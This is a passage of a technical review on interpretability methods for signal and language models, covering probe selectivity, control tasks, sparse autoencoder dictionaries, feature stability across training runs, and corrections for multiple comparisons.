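Suppose a linear probe is 90% accurate at labelling series as rising or falling and 55% accurate on the control labels. Its selectivity, the difference between the two, is 0.35. A larger probe reaches 95% and 85%, so its selectivity is 0.10. The larger probe is more accurate but gives weaker evidence about the hidden states, because it could have learned nearly any labelling. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multilayer probes with similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging.

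Signals have no vocabulary whose items could be given random labels, and two patches of real measurements are rarely identical, so the control needs some other structure that a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, uses position. One of its controls gives all hidden states at the same position one random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels scored higher than this second control, by an average AUROC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, so they detect more than position.

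For medical recordings, the equivalent structure is the patient. One could give every patient a random label and train a probe to predict it. If the same patients appear in the training and test data, a probe can score well just by identifying the patient, so high accuracy on a real diagnosis would also be suspect. Putting different patients in the two sets removes the problem.

When the target is a number, accuracy has to give way to error. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the targets ten times, averages the resulting errors and calculates

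probe error reduction = 1 − error on the real targets / error on the shuffled targets

This would make Pandey and colleagues' probe errors comparable across concepts. Suppose the errors on shuffled targets are 0.02 for frequencies and 7,500 for change times, the same as from always guessing the average. If the real probes had errors of 0.01 and 750, the fractional reductions would be 0.5 and 0.9. Change times would then be easier to recover than frequencies, although their raw error would be 75,000 times as large.

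Control tasks may make a selective probe look unselective. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74% on random part-of-speech labels, although other tests suggested that it was unusually selective. The paper explains that the control rests on the assumption that hidden states cannot contain the random labels. But a hidden state that identifies a word also determines the word's random label, just as a hidden state that identifies a patient determines any random label assigned to that patient.

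A selective probe also doesn't show that the network computed anything. The slope probe on the two-value patch would be highly selective, since it succeeds on slopes and fails on random labels, yet it reads from a network with random weights. Measuring selectivity therefore cannot replace comparisons with an untrained network or a probe on the raw signal.

### Sparse features and ordinary probes

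If the features of a sparse dictionary correspond to real concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should have an advantage over one that uses the raw hidden state. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 collections of texts with yes-or-no labels. For each collection, they chose the method that did best on validation data and then applied it to new data. When sparse autoencoder probes were among the options, they were chosen for 14 collections, and the overall results were slightly worse than without them. The probes also gave no overall advantage when data were scarce, classes were unequal or labels were wrong.

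The comparison depends heavily on how strong the ordinary probe is. When both probes used only the last token, the sparse probe did better on 2.2% of the datasets. When the sparse probe could also use each feature's maximum over the whole text, it did better on 19.6%. This fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probe could learn which tokens matter.

One result does favour single features. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that responds to ungrammatical sentences and often disagreed with the labels of a standard grammar dataset. Three language models voting together judged 25% of a sample of the labels wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature was clearly more accurate than an ordinary probe trained on the same dataset's labels. Perhaps a single feature has too few adjustable weights to learn the mistakes. If so, single features might also be useful for heart recordings, where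 the training labels come from machine reports, but testing this would require corrected diagnoses. Ordinary probes also helped uncover the labelling errors, so finding them did not require a dictionary.

A follow-up from 2026 asks how much of a dictionary has to be learned at all. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values and trained the rest. In one version, the decoder's directions never change. In a second, they can move, but only as far as a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their random starting points. In a third, the encoder is fixed instead. These are results for a BatchTopK dictionary on Google's Gemma-2-2B:

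| Measure | Fully trained | Fixed directions | Nearly fixed directions | Fixed encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy of the best single feature as a probe | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Success at editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Descriptions of features with nearly fixed directions scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual measures are not enough to show that a dictionary is meaningful.

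That is fair, but their summary compares the trained dictionary with whichever restricted version did best on each measure. No single restricted version matches it on every measure, and across all their models the trained dictionaries were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons. "Nearly fixed" is also less restrictive than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any one direction perpendicular to the start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so training could still change these features considerably.

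Trained features had a clearer lead over random directions in Duan's benchmark, at least for the heart-signal model CSFM.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether autoencoders recover known directions. They built artificial hidden states from 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much rarer than others, the autoencoders reconstructed 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones. TopK, the fourth, recovered 43%. If real signals behave similarly, a dictionary could reconstruct hidden states well and still have no feature for a rare arrhythmia.

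### Training the dictionary again

Training a dictionary starts from random numbers, so researchers can repeat it with different starting numbers and see which features return. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for language models. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% recurred in a second run. TopK dictionaries varied more from run to run than those with an L1 penalty. This matters for signal models because Mishra used TopK and Duan and colleagues used BatchTopK, a similar method.

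A feature that fails to return may still reflect something real. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that several runs can recover the same small subspace but divide it into different directions. Periodic signals offer a natural example, though it is our own and not theirs. Any sine wave of a given frequency is a mixture of two components:

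A sin(ωt + φ) = a sin ωt + b cos ωt

If a model represents the wave by a and b, all its phases lie in one plane. One dictionary might divide this plane into features for waves that start at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and another into features for 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees. The nearest features in the two dictionaries have a cosine similarity of only 0.71, so none would match under a strict rule, even though both dictionaries describe the same daily cycle. A name such as "daily cycle" would then apply to the plane as a whole, while a name such as "morning rise" would apply to a single feature that depends on the training run.

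Retraining with a larger dictionary can have a similar effect, by splitting broad features such as steepness into narrower ones.

Stability seems to indicate which features are worth naming. Gerasimov and colleagues report that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features have weak individual effects, and many respond to rare surface details of the text. Labels such as those for Yeo and colleagues' intensive-care features should come with a note of how often each feature reappeared when training was repeated.

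### Inputs that fit the name but leave the feature silent

Descriptions are based on the inputs that activate a feature, so they tend to be too broad. Sensitivity here means the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the feature. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a feature described as responding to mentions of living rooms recognised them in English text with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the texts into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 and the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all, so "the English phrase *living room*" would have been a better name.

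Suppose we test a feature called "level shift up" on 100 series with an upward jump and 100 without. If it is active on 30 of the series with a jump and 2 of those without, 94% of its responses are correct, but its sensitivity is only 30%. A labeller who sees only the strongest responses would not see the 70 jumps the feature missed. Those jumps might be too small, too noisy or too close to the end of the series, and if we knew which, we could name the feature more precisely.

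This test is easier with signals than with text. A formula can produce any number of jumps of known size and position, whereas someone testing a text feature has to find or write suitable sentences. The test would be especially useful for the 1,024 features that have this same name in Mishra's middle layer. If each responds to only a small share of jumps, the test would distinguish them by which jumps they respond to.

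### 81,920 correlations

Mishra compared 8,192 features with ten named properties, which makes 81,920 correlations for each dictionary. If no feature were related to any property, about 819 correlations would still pass a threshold that chance exceeds 1% of the time. If the properties were also unrelated to one another, about 780 features would receive names. Dead features cannot match anything, so in the last encoder layer, where 54% of features are active, the expected number of chance correlations falls to about 442.

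The 819 is only an average. If 1,000 features are near-copies of one another, an accidental match for one is a match for all of them, so a single coincidence can account for every feature in a category.

The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 1% to about 0.00001%. With 100 synthetic series, this raises the correlation needed for a match from about 0.26 to about 0.50. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It multiplies the smallest p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong by chance) by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds the threshold. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim applied it to their seven models. MOMENT-Small had the second-smallest p-value, 0.011, which is below the usual limit of 0.05, but multiplying it by six gives 0.066, which is above it. Only NuTime passed, though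 the test can't show that pretraining made no difference to the other six.

A match can pass a correction and still be weak. With 10,000 series, a correlation of 0.06 would pass even the stricter correction, though it explains less than 1% of the variation in a feature's activation.

A more direct check is to choose the names using some series and test them on held-out ones. Of 819 accidental matches, about eight would pass the 1% threshold again. The check therefore removes most accidental matches, but it can't distinguish between properties that the generator always combines, such as upward jumps and high final values.

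A third option is to shuffle the labels by reassigning the properties among the series at random, then repeat the entire naming procedure, including the choice of the best match, and count the names. Shuffling leaves the activations unchanged, so near-copies remain near-copies and the count reflects them. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how widely the count varies.

With real recordings, one has to shuffle whole recordings instead of single patches, because neighbouring patches resemble each other. If a feature's activation and a signal statistic each have a correlation of φ₁ and φ₂ with their own previous value, and this dependence fades as in an AR(1) series, n patches are worth only about

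n · (1 − φ₁φ₂) / (1 + φ₁φ₂)

independent ones. With both at 0.9, 1,000 patches count as 105. Shuffling the patches one by one would destroy this dependence and make accidental matches look rarer than they are.
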